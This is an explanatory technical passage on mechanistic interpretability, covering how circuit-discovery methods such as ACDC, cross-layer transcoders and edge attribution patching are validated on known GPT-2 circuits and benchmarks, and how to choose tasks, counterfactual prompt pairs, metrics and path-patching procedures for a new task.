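*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the circuit as a path through three groups of components. Early components, including the first MLP block, respond to the start year. Attention heads in the middle layers pass this information on, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. This last step is divided among the individual neurons that make up those blocks. When Conmy and colleagues ran the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, the probability difference was 72%, compared with 84% for the whole model on the same prompts.

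### Testing transcoders on greater-than

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes an MLP block hard to interpret. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates the block in a more readable form. It takes the block's input, activates a few features out of a very large set, and predicts the block's output by adding up vectors attached to the active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and every later one.

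*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests this method on greater-than. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 589,824 features, 49,152 in each of the 12 layers, and about 79 are active at a time. Its "token accuracy" is 59%, which presumably means that the model's top prediction stays the same for 59% of tokens when the transcoder replaces all the MLP blocks. When studying a particular prompt, the researchers added each block's reconstruction error back in. This makes the output the same as GPT-2's, but the graph then contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

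The researchers first built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph shows how much each input token, feature and error node contributes directly to later features and to the candidate answers. For each of the ten highest-scoring answers, they kept the 16 features that contributed most, which gave 160 features before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts that differed only in the start year and calculated each feature's contribution to every possible end year:

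contribution = a × (d · u)

Here a is the feature's activation on that prompt, d is the sum of the vectors the feature writes to its own and later layers, and u is the vector that converts the final residual stream into a score for that end year. The result is a heatmap for each feature, with start years as rows and end years as columns.

Much of the graph matched the original analysis. Influence flowed from the token "11" to the last position, and most of the active features were in later layers. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" was in layer 8. It lowered the scores of end years up to about 12 and raised those of later ones, especially above 60. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the larger years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another influential feature had its boundary near 15 and also responded to prices and percentages.

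There were several differences. The layer 8 feature hardly depended on the start year, so it would promote 62 even after a start year of 90. Other features were very narrow, and one was active only when the start year was 11. The 14th most influential of the 137 features promoted small numbers. The researchers also found features for even numbers, multiples of five and numbers ending in 2, none of which has a clear counterpart in the original circuit.

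It is not very surprising that the layer 8 feature is insensitive to the start year, because only *a* changes with the start year in the formula. Every row of a feature's heatmap is therefore the same pattern at a different strength, and no single feature can move the boundary as the start year changes. This is also broadly true of a neuron, which writes one fixed vector. The model can move the boundary only by activating different combinations of units, so the sum of many features should be compared with the sum of many neurons. Goodfire's heatmaps show one feature at a time. Adding these features together would not be enough, because they all come from the graph for 1711, and a feature that is active only for start years in the 80s would be missing.

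Some of the unfamiliar features may appear because the researchers ranked features by their contribution to likely answers, whereas the original analysis measured the gap between valid and invalid years. A feature that promotes small numbers favours "18" over "80", which is reasonable for a war that began in 1711, but it doesn't help rule out years before 11. A feature for multiples of five could also rank highly because it favours "20".

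Other explanations are harder to rule out. The transcoder may have divided the computation into pieces that GPT-2 doesn't use. The original analysis may have missed real structure, perhaps because it combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also warns that researchers designed this kind of attribution for ordinary transformers, where each unit writes to the residual stream once, and that it may not apply to features that write several times.

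Further tests could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could choose features using every start year and rank them by their effect on the probability difference. If the differences then disappeared, the selection method was probably responsible. They could also ablate the even-number feature and see whether the model's answers change, since a feature with no effect would probably be an artefact. Finally, they could train a second transcoder from a different random seed and check whether the same features reappear, as they usually should if they reflect something in GPT-2 rather than a single training run.

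Goodfire concludes that the results validate transcoders' ability to find interesting structure semi-automatically. That seems fair, since the method found relevant features without the laborious patching of the original study. But the results are weaker evidence that the transcoder recovered the circuit, because the researchers hand-picked the features they discuss for being clear or interesting and did not confirm their roles by ablating them.

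### Repeating the test with an open library

The free *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes such tests much easier to run. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders for it and a prompt, and the library builds an attribution graph. It works with open models of up to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't train transcoders, so the user has to find a set or train one with other software.

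By default, the library traces contributions to the ten most likely next tokens, or to fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. The user can instead trace the difference between logits, which would avoid crediting features that only make a number likely. The library can also set a feature to a chosen value and rerun the model, so the user can run the ablation test on Goodfire's unfamiliar features.

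Hanna and colleagues describe two limitations that affect the choice of reference circuit. The method holds the attention weights fixed to calculate contributions exactly, so the graph often leaves out the features that determine where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. If the graph missed this step, a user would learn little about whether the software was working, so greater-than is a better first test. The graph can also omit important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes, so a missing component is hard to interpret without first checking how large that share is.

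### Counting correct and incorrect connections

Goodfire compared the two circuits by eye. When the reference circuit lists every connection, or edge, between components, researchers can count matches instead. Suppose a small model has 20 edges, five of which belong to the reference circuit, and a tool returns six edges, including four of those five.

true-positive rate = correct edges found / edges in the circuit = 4/5 = 80%

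false-positive rate = wrong edges returned / edges outside the circuit = 2/15 ≈ 13%

Both numbers are necessary because a tool that returned all 20 edges would have a perfect true-positive rate. In a real model, even a low false-positive rate can be a problem. Conmy and colleagues divided GPT-2 small into 32,923 edges, and their version of the greater-than circuit has 262. A false-positive rate of 1% would mean 327 wrong edges, which is more than the circuit contains.

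Most tools have a setting that controls how many edges they return. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every setting gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the tool's performance. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that ranks edges at random scores about 0.5.

Conmy and colleagues used this method to test ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for a circuit by patching:

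1. Start with the whole model, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, take each incoming edge in turn and replace what it carries with its value from a counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how far the new predictions are from the whole model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.
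4. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than τ, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

The edges that remain are the circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller one.

In the paper's best-known result, ACDC kept 68 edges for the greater-than task, covering all five types of component in the published circuit. The original researchers had already found all of these edges, so there were no false positives. But ACDC missed most of the edges in the 262-edge version of the circuit, for a true-positive rate of at most 26%.

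That run also used the task's own measure, the probability difference, instead of KL divergence. Across all thresholds, the probability difference gave an AUC of 0.461, while KL divergence gave 0.853. One good run can therefore be misleading about how well a tool usually performs. The table shows how much ACDC's AUC depended on the measure and on the values that replaced removed edges. The docstring task is to choose the right variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the last two rows are for tiny models built to specification with a program called Tracr.

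| Task | Counterfactual values, KL divergence | Counterfactual values, task's own measure | Zeros, KL divergence | Zeros, task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Tracr, proportions | not applicable | 0.679 | not applicable | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | not applicable | 0.200 | not applicable | 1.000 |

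Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve pessimistically, so a score slightly below 0.5 may not mean the tool did worse than chance. But the algorithm's results on IOI and greater-than range from excellent to useless depending on the settings. Before applying it to a new task, researchers should test it on a known circuit with the same settings they plan to use.

On IOI, one run returned nine heads, all in the published circuit of 26, and these nine were enough to do the task. The run used only 50 sentences from a single template, so it is weak evidence about other wordings. It also missed the negative name movers. With logit difference as the measure, ACDC did not find them at any threshold, because removing a component that hurts the score looks like an improvement. With KL divergence and a very low threshold, it found them, along with several heads not in the published circuit.

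ACDC also has trouble when either of two components is enough to produce an effect. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model with two such heads. Removing the first head ACDC tested made no difference because the other was still there, so ACDC deleted the first and then had to keep the second. The result depends on which head it tests first. Backup heads could cause the same problem in a trained model.

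### Models built to contain a known circuit

A researcher writes a short program in a language called RASP, and Tracr translates it into the weights of a transformer. Because the program determines the circuit, there is no uncertainty about the reference circuit.

The resulting models are unlike trained ones. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero. Each feature also has its own dimensions, whereas trained models are thought to pack many features into the same ones. These differences matter when choosing a tool's settings. Someone who tuned ACDC on Tracr models would replace removed edges with zeros, which gives a perfect score on both models. On IOI, the same choice lowers the AUC from 0.869 to 0.539.

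InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that combine a known circuit with more realistic weights. Gupta and colleagues took 85 circuits from Tracr programs, added a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and trained a new model to implement each one. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a particular component, usually an attention head or an MLP block. In training, they repeatedly ran the algorithm on one input while replacing the value of one step with its value on a second input, and did the same in the transformer with the component assigned to that step. The training penalised the transformer whenever its output differed from the algorithm's.

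This procedure, interchange intervention training, never swaps the activations of components without an assigned step, so those components can take over part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped these activations too and added a penalty for any resulting change in the output. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of test every time on held-out inputs.

The stricter training worked much better than the original version, which left several components outside the intended circuit with large effects. The new models' weights were also distributed much like those of ordinary trained models. However, when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, though it also fits the common view that this method is unreliable.

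Gupta and colleagues then used the 16 main models to compare methods. ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. Earlier comparisons on published circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two. Plain edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, did poorly.

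Plain edge attribution patching may have done poorly because of the models more than the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. Such small gradients would give a gradient-based method little information, but a model trained in the usual way might not have this problem.

### Scoring without an answer key

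A benchmark doesn't need a reference circuit if it tests whether the circuit a tool finds behaves like the model. The circuit part of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses this test on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measured the faithfulness of each. One score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. A method scores worse if it leaves out components such as the negative name movers, because the circuit then does the task better than the model does. A separate score, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that do the task well and suits researchers who only want the components that help.

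Mueller and colleagues also trained their own model with a known IOI circuit, following the InterpBench approach, and calculated each method's AUC on it. The table compares some of these results with the methods' distance from perfect faithfulness on two ordinary models.

| Method | AUC on the model with a known circuit (higher is better) | Distance on IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance on IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
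|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients, inputs varied | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same with integrated gradients, activations varied | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
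| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Both versions with integrated gradients used counterfactual values. The version that varies the inputs did best on average across the benchmark, and the version that varies the activations did best on the model with the known circuit. Methods that score whole components did badly on the ordinary models, probably because adding a component to the circuit also adds all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit large.

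Most surprisingly, exact patching scored below random on the model with a known circuit, where most of the gradient-based estimates did much better. It was the best method on GPT-2 small and mediocre on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its scores may have been lower because they had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. ACDC partly avoids this problem because it tests each edge with the earlier ones already removed.

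A change to a method can also raise one kind of score and lower the other. Using average values instead of counterfactual ones slightly improved edge attribution patching on the known circuit, but made it much worse on GPT-2 small. This may be partly because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values, which favours methods that also use them.

These results give a provisional ranking. The known-circuit column comes from a single model, and plain edge attribution patching did well on that model after doing poorly on the 16 models in InterpBench. The benchmark has a public leaderboard that scores new submissions on a private test set, so the methods in the 2025 paper are only a baseline.

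### Can the reference circuits be trusted?

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that published circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and miss important ones. For example, their 37-edge version of the docstring circuit, run on its own, gave the wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one on average (a difference of −1.6), whereas the whole model favoured the right one (0.48). Yet ACDC had its highest AUC for a trained model on this task, so close agreement with a reference circuit does not show that either circuit explains the behaviour.

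A tool can also score lower for a correct result if the known circuit contains errors. On the docstring task, ACDC found head 1.0, which was missing from the original eight-head circuit. The original researchers later added this head to improve the circuit's performance. Two of the original eight heads turned out not to matter on these prompts.

Even a good published analysis rarely lists every edge, so whoever runs the test has to fill in the rest, and those choices affect every score. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the published diagram had an arrow. They also included the MLP blocks, which brought the total to 1,041 edges. For greater-than, they left out many early connections that the original circuit included, because these would have made up more than half the edges.

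Published circuits can still be useful despite these problems, because some parts, such as the IOI name movers, have much better support than others. Researchers can decide before the run which components the tool must find, and treat any others it finds as candidates to test by ablation. Another drawback is that an AI agent running the analysis may remember the published answer.

Models built to contain a known circuit make it easier to check a tool's answer reliably, but they are less realistic. Each InterpBench model is very small and does only one thing, while a language model has many overlapping abilities. Gupta and colleagues accept this but argue that their benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in these simple models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

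This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a built model can be difficult in ways that a trained one is not, such as having unusually small gradients. ACDC with counterfactual values scored 0.200 on the Tracr model that reverses lists, but 0.869 on IOI. Exact patching scored below random on a built model but produced the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Neither case refutes Gupta and colleagues, since the published IOI circuit may be wrong and a faithful circuit may still contain the wrong edges. But a failure on a built model is a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the tool, for example by checking the size of the gradients or changing the replacement values.

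## Choosing the new task, the prompt pairs and the metric

Once a tool has recovered a known circuit, a researcher can try it on a behaviour that nobody has explained. The result will depend heavily on which task they pick, which counterfactual prompts they write and how they measure an effect. They have to make these choices before patching, because it is easy to adjust them afterwards until a circuit appears.

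### What makes a task suitable

The model has to be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues tested four models on the same tasks. GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and none of the addition problems. Patching would still rank its components on the multiple-choice questions, but the ranking would have almost no successful behaviour to explain. Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered all of those questions correctly, so it is a better choice for that task. The model should also do well on the counterfactual prompts, since patching uses their activations to supply the other answer.

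The answer should be a single token, because the usual measures compare scores at one position. The same answer can be one token in one model and several in another. For example, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 treat the numbers in Mueller and colleagues' arithmetic problems as single tokens, but Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 split them into digits. It also helps if there is one natural wrong answer, as there is in IOI, and if a short program could do the task.

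Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak chose the docstring task in 2023 by searching for something a very small model could do. They compared two transformers that had attention heads but no MLP blocks, one with three layers and one with four, and scanned Python code for places where the four-layer model did much better. One such place was in docstrings that list a function's arguments in the same order as its definition. If the definition has "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The four-layer model predicted the correct name about 75% of the time.

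The model could reach that answer in at least three ways. It could find the last name described and take the next one in the definition, count the lines of documentation, or rule out the names already described and take the earliest one left. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model used at least the first two, so patching would have mixed them together. They therefore added more names to the definition so that counting and elimination would give the wrong name. Accuracy fell to 56% (chance was 17%), and the average logit difference was only 0.5. They accepted the weaker signal because the task had fewer possible explanations.

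The search found a good task, but the contrast that led to it turned out to mean little, because the circuit needs only three layers and three-layer models with MLP blocks can also do the task.

### How far to move from the original task

A close variant, such as IOI with different wording, tests whether a circuit is robust. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied close variants in protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. The models had to fill a gap in a repeated segment by copying from its other occurrence. The repeats were either random and identical, natural and identical, or natural and slightly different because of mutations. The circuits for the three variants overlapped heavily. The circuit for mutated repeats also worked on identical ones, but the circuits for identical repeats did not fully recover performance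 on mutated ones. Researchers should therefore test each variant's circuit on the other variants, because testing only the mutated-repeat circuit on identical repeats would have made the three mechanisms look interchangeable.

A more distant task tests whether the components have a general function. It should need a similar algorithm but look different, like the Colored Objects task, in which the model names the colour of one item in a list. Finding the same heads there is stronger evidence of a general function than finding them on a close variant. Their absence is weaker evidence against one, since the model may have a second way of doing similar things.

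An unrelated task can serve as a negative control, but some of the same heads may still appear. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 small's attention heads on the greater-than task, which has little in common with IOI. With a logit-based measure, they detected five heads, including 6.9, an induction head in the IOI circuit. With KL divergence, they also detected 10.7, a negative name mover. A narrower prediction would therefore be more useful, for example that the three name movers will not appear together.

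### Building a prompt pair

The following example is a new copying task for GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete a surname:

"When Mary Stone and John Baker arrived, the manager spoke to Mary"

The right answer is "Stone", and the natural wrong answer is "Baker". The prompt has 13 tokens, at positions 0 to 12. An induction head could do the task by finding the earlier "Mary" and copying the word after it. The researcher would first measure how often the model scores the right answer above the wrong one across many names.

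Each of these counterfactuals changes one kind of information, keeps the tokens aligned and makes "Baker" the right answer:

| Change | Counterfactual prompt | Positions that differ | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last name in the sentence | When Mary Stone and John Baker arrived, the manager spoke to John | 12 | Whose surname the model has to find |
| Surnames swapped | When Mary Baker and John Stone arrived, the manager spoke to Mary | 2, 5 | Which surname the model copies |
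| First names swapped | When John Stone and Mary Baker arrived, the manager spoke to Mary | 1, 4 | How the model links first names to surnames |

These counterfactuals will reveal different components. At "Stone", a previous token head should record that the word before was "Mary", which an induction head depends on. Under the first change, everything before position 12 is the same in both runs, so patching the previous token head at "Stone" has no effect, however important the head is. Under the second, "Mary" still comes right before "Stone", so the previous token head's output should hardly change, and only the third change should reveal that head.

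Zhang and Nanda found the same problem in IOI. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", every measure they tried missed at least two of the three name movers. When they instead kept the second "John" and changed the other two names to random ones, logit difference and KL divergence detected all three name movers, but no measure detected the S-inhibition heads. Someone using only one of these counterfactuals would have found about half of the algorithm.

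*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends small changes between the paired prompts for exploring, because small changes narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, it recommends changing everything that matters under the hypothesis.

The model should also treat the replacement words like the originals. In the docstring work, the researchers once replaced "param" with "arg" and got confusing results, because one head treats "param" specially.

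### Two counterfactuals that mislead

A counterfactual prompt can change too much. "After two weeks of heavy rain the river rose and flooded the old" has the same length as the surname prompt, and patching from it would certainly disrupt the answer. But it would also flag heads that detect people, follow the grammar or signal that a surname is due. The head that copies "Stone" would probably be flagged too, and the results wouldn't distinguish it from the others.

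Adding random noise to a word's embedding can also change too much. Earlier research had used noise to study how models recall facts, and Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping in a similar word. On 500 IOI prompts, the name movers normally gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' original outputs brought back the whole logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise removed the information about the name and also seems to have disrupted the heads that use it.

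The choice between noise and word swaps also changed other results. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the MLP blocks in the early-middle layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as word swaps did. For addition and subtraction in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, word swaps gave the sharper peak, so there is no simple way to correct results obtained with noise. On the greater-than task, the two methods identified mostly different attention heads, and those from word swaps matched the published circuit better. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever the tokens can be aligned, which seems right.

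The other kind of bad counterfactual lets the model still work out the answer. "When Anna Stone and John Baker arrived, the manager spoke to Mary" breaks the link between "Mary" and "Stone", but the model could still prefer "Stone" by elimination, since "Baker" belongs to John. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the original prompt, −3 on a good counterfactual and +2 on this one. A head responsible for half the change would move the logit difference by 3 with the good counterfactual but by only 0.5 with the bad one. A random error of 0.1 would be less than 2% of the good pair's gap but 10% of the bad pair's. The bad pair would also fail to reveal any head that does the elimination, because that head does the same work in both runs.

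Pomerants and colleagues observed something similar in proteins. They made counterfactuals by altering the copy that the model could read from. Altering 20% of its amino acids hurt the predictions much less than altering all of them. Even changing them all had less effect in natural proteins than in random sequences, probably because natural proteins contain other clues. They also altered a segment at the same distance on the other side of the gap, to check that losing the repeat caused the worse predictions. They discarded any pair whose counterfactual did not change the model's answer.

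They then searched for circuits using four kinds of strong alteration. The circuits differed in size but shared a core, and each worked about as well when tested with the other alterations. This is consistent with Zhang and Nanda's results, because all four alterations removed the same information, whereas changing different names in IOI removes different information. The exact replacement words probably matter less than which information the change removes.

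### Writing down predictions

Before patching, the researcher should write down which components ought to reappear and what would count as a failure. For the surname task, the predictions might look like this:

| Heads in the IOI circuit | Prediction for the surname task | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token (2.2, 4.11) | An effect at the two surnames when the first names are swapped | Neither head has a detectable effect there |
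| Induction (5.5, 6.9) | Both among the ten strongest heads at the final name, under all three changes | Either head is missing from the ten |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Little effect, because the model has no repeated name to avoid | Two or more are among the ten strongest |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | None, since they might copy surnames or might not | Not applicable |

The wording of a prediction affects how much it can show. If a tool ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, at least one of the two induction heads would land in the top ten about 13% of the time, but both would only 0.4% of the time. "An induction head will appear" is therefore a weak prediction, and it is even weaker if the researcher can decide afterwards what counts as an induction head.

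The researcher need not make a prediction about the name movers, as long as they treat anything they find there as a hypothesis to test on new prompts. The written plan should also fix the prompts, the measure and the threshold, and include the negative control.

If head 6.9 is missing, the researcher should test whether a backup head compensated for the patch, instead of assuming that one did.

### Choosing the metric

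Logit difference, the probability of the right answer and KL divergence can all give different rankings. KL divergence compares the whole distribution of next words before and after a patch:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is a word's probability without the patch, q is its probability with the patch, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In this invented example, only four words can follow the surname prompt, and the researcher patches three heads in turn.

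| Patch | Stone | Baker | and | about | Logit difference | Change in P(Stone) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3% | 30% | 7% | 3.0 | – | 0 |
| Head A | 54% | 12% | 28% | 6% | 1.5 | −6 points | 0.05 |
| Head B | 40% | 2% | 47% | 11% | 3.0 | −20 points | 0.09 |
| Head C | 60% | 3% | 12% | 25% | 3.0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Head A helps choose between the surnames, head B makes any surname more likely, and head C affects how the sentence continues if no surname follows. Logit difference picks out only head A. Probability ranks head B first, and KL divergence ranks head C first. Since the task is to choose the right surname, logit difference is the most useful metric here. If the researcher wanted to know how the model predicts that a surname comes next, logit difference would miss head B.

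Probability is also a weak metric because the same increase in a word's logit can raise its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, and one of 30% to 76%.

Probability can also miss components that hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda patched activations from the original prompt into the counterfactual run and looked for an increase in the right name's probability. That probability averaged only 3% before patching, so no head could lower the average by more than 3 points. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 2.7 points, so they missed the negative name mover 11.10, which caused a drop of 2.2 points. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. When the counterfactual used three unrelated names, the right name's probability was only 0.05% before patching. Probability missed both negative name movers in this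 case, but logit difference could still detect them.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, but it can mislead too. A patch that damages the model until it gives both surnames equal logits can appear to restore half of the behaviour, as an empty circuit can. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. A patch that really restores the behaviour should make "Stone" more likely and "Baker" less likely.

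Later work has mostly refined this advice. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when they give different results. Mueller and colleagues also chose logit difference for their 2025 benchmark, but they note that no measure is perfect and that the measure, like the counterfactual, helps define the task. Pomerants and colleagues used the log probability of the right amino acid, which is reasonable when there are 19 wrong answers and no obvious one to compare it with. However, log probability barely changes once the probability of the right answer is close to 1.

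The choice of metric also depends on the tool. Zhang and Nanda tested patches to single attention heads and small groups of MLP layers, in models of up to six billion parameters. Their advice may not apply to a tool like ACDC, which removes many connections and usually did better on the published circuits with KL divergence.

### How many prompts, and where to get them

The number of prompts limits how small an effect the researcher can detect. If a head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, its average has a standard error of 0.14 over 50 prompts and 0.045 over 500. Wang and colleagues' threshold for backup heads was about 0.07, so distinguishing an effect of that size from zero by two standard errors would take around 800 prompts. Zhang and Nanda used 200 to 500 prompts for their circuit experiments, which is enough for the main heads but not for all the marginal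 ones.

A circuit search needs more data when the units are smaller. Pomerants and colleagues repeated their search five times with new samples, using 500 sequences to find each circuit and another 500 to score it. In their main model, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

The scoring prompts should be new in more than their randomly chosen names. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues gave each split of their data its own templates, names, objects and places, so a circuit that depended on one sentence pattern would do worse on the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on their benchmark, explains that each original prompt is always paired with the same counterfactual, so that every tool is tested on the same pairs.

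Researchers usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close brackets in code, did this and then made counterfactuals by replacing a token for one opening bracket with a token for two. This changes the number of brackets to close but not the number of tokens. Filtering gives a cleaner signal, but the resulting circuit explains only the model's successes, so a study should report how many prompts it dropped.

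Prompt pairs are much harder to make from ordinary datasets, whose questions rarely come in matched pairs. Seth and colleagues call making these pairs the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely confined to a few standard tasks, and their CircuitKIT software can generate some counterfactuals by swapping names or other words. Mueller and colleagues used a set of school science questions that had no common template, so they could change only the order of the answers or the letters that label them. Patching with such pairs can show how a model selects the letter "D", but it reveals little about how the model arrives at the fact that tigers get their stripes from their parents.

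When the prompts can't be aligned, it may still be possible to align the model's responses. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) did this for the written reasoning of two open models, matching tokens by position in the response and measuring how much of the KL divergence between the two conditions a patch removed. Patching the chosen groups of tokens together removed much more than patching the same number of random tokens, so the chosen tokens do seem to matter, but it still removed only 16% of the divergence in one model and 19% in the other.

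## Tracing the circuit on the new task

Once the task, prompts and metric are fixed, the researcher can start patching. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend first patching whole residual stream vectors to find which layers and positions hold the relevant information, then single heads and MLP blocks, and finally the connections between components. At each stage, the researcher also has to choose which of the two runs receives the patch, and this choice can affect the result.

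### Is the component needed, or is it enough?

Inserting a component's counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer. Researchers call this noising, although it involves no random noise. Denoising inserts the component's original activations into the counterfactual run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the right answer.

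Suppose component C reads from components A and B and produces the answer. In an AND arrangement, C gives the right answer only if both A and B carry the original prompt's information. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough.

| Component patched | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Answer breaks | No change | No change | Answer returns |
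| B alone | Answer breaks | No change | No change | Answer returns |
| C alone | Answer breaks | Answer returns | Answer breaks | Answer returns |

Denoising A alone has no effect in the AND case because B still carries the counterfactual's information, and noising A alone has no effect in the OR case because B still carries the original's. A researcher who used only one direction would miss both heads in one of the two cases. A head that matters only in denoising may have a substitute, and a head that matters only in noising may need a partner. Patching two heads together can confirm either guess, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so pairwise patching is practical only for a short list of heads.

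When restoring a late component is enough to recover the answer, the component can look as if it did the whole task alone, even if it depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's saved activation already reflects what the head did on the original prompt, so restoring the neuron restores the answer without restoring the head.

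### Path patching in four passes

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show how the effect reached the answer. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching of A can give the same result in both cases. Path patching can tell them apart because it limits the change to one receiver.

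In the surname task from the previous section, a researcher might ask whether previous token head 2.2 (the sender) helps induction head 5.5 (the receiver) find the right surname. The relevant input is 5.5's keys at "Stone" and "Baker", and the counterfactual is the prompt with the first names swapped. The procedure, which Wang and colleagues introduced, takes four forward passes:

1. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
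2. Run the counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with 2.2's output from the counterfactual run, holding every other head at its saved original output. Record the keys that 5.5 would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give 5.5 the recorded keys, and let everything after it run normally. Measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls from +3 to +1, head 2.2 contributes 2 to it through head 5.5's keys. Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 rules out indirect effects of head 2.2 on head 5.5, such as those through head 4.11.

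All senders share passes 1 and 2, so each sender needs two more. Only the 60 heads in layers 0 to 4 can affect head 5.5, and testing them all takes 122 passes per prompt pair. A head from layer 5 or later is also worth testing as a check, because its effect should be exactly zero. When the receiver is the final residual stream, pass 3 produces the answer and pass 4 is unnecessary.

The earlier warning about copying code applies here too, because published descriptions differ on which run supplies the activations and which receives them. Wang and colleagues insert activations from sentences with three unrelated names into the original run, whereas *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* labels its prompts A and B and inserts activations from A into the run on B.

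### Working backwards from the output

To find a whole circuit, the researcher starts at the output and repeats path patching one stage at a time. The heads that most affect the output become the receivers for the next stage. A head has three inputs, so each stage splits into separate searches for the heads that affect its queries, its keys and its values. For IOI, the search went like this:

| Receiver | Position | Heads found |
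|---|---|---|
| Output | "to" | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (help); 10.7 and 11.10 (hurt) |
| Name movers' queries | "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | Second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Induction heads' keys | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 |

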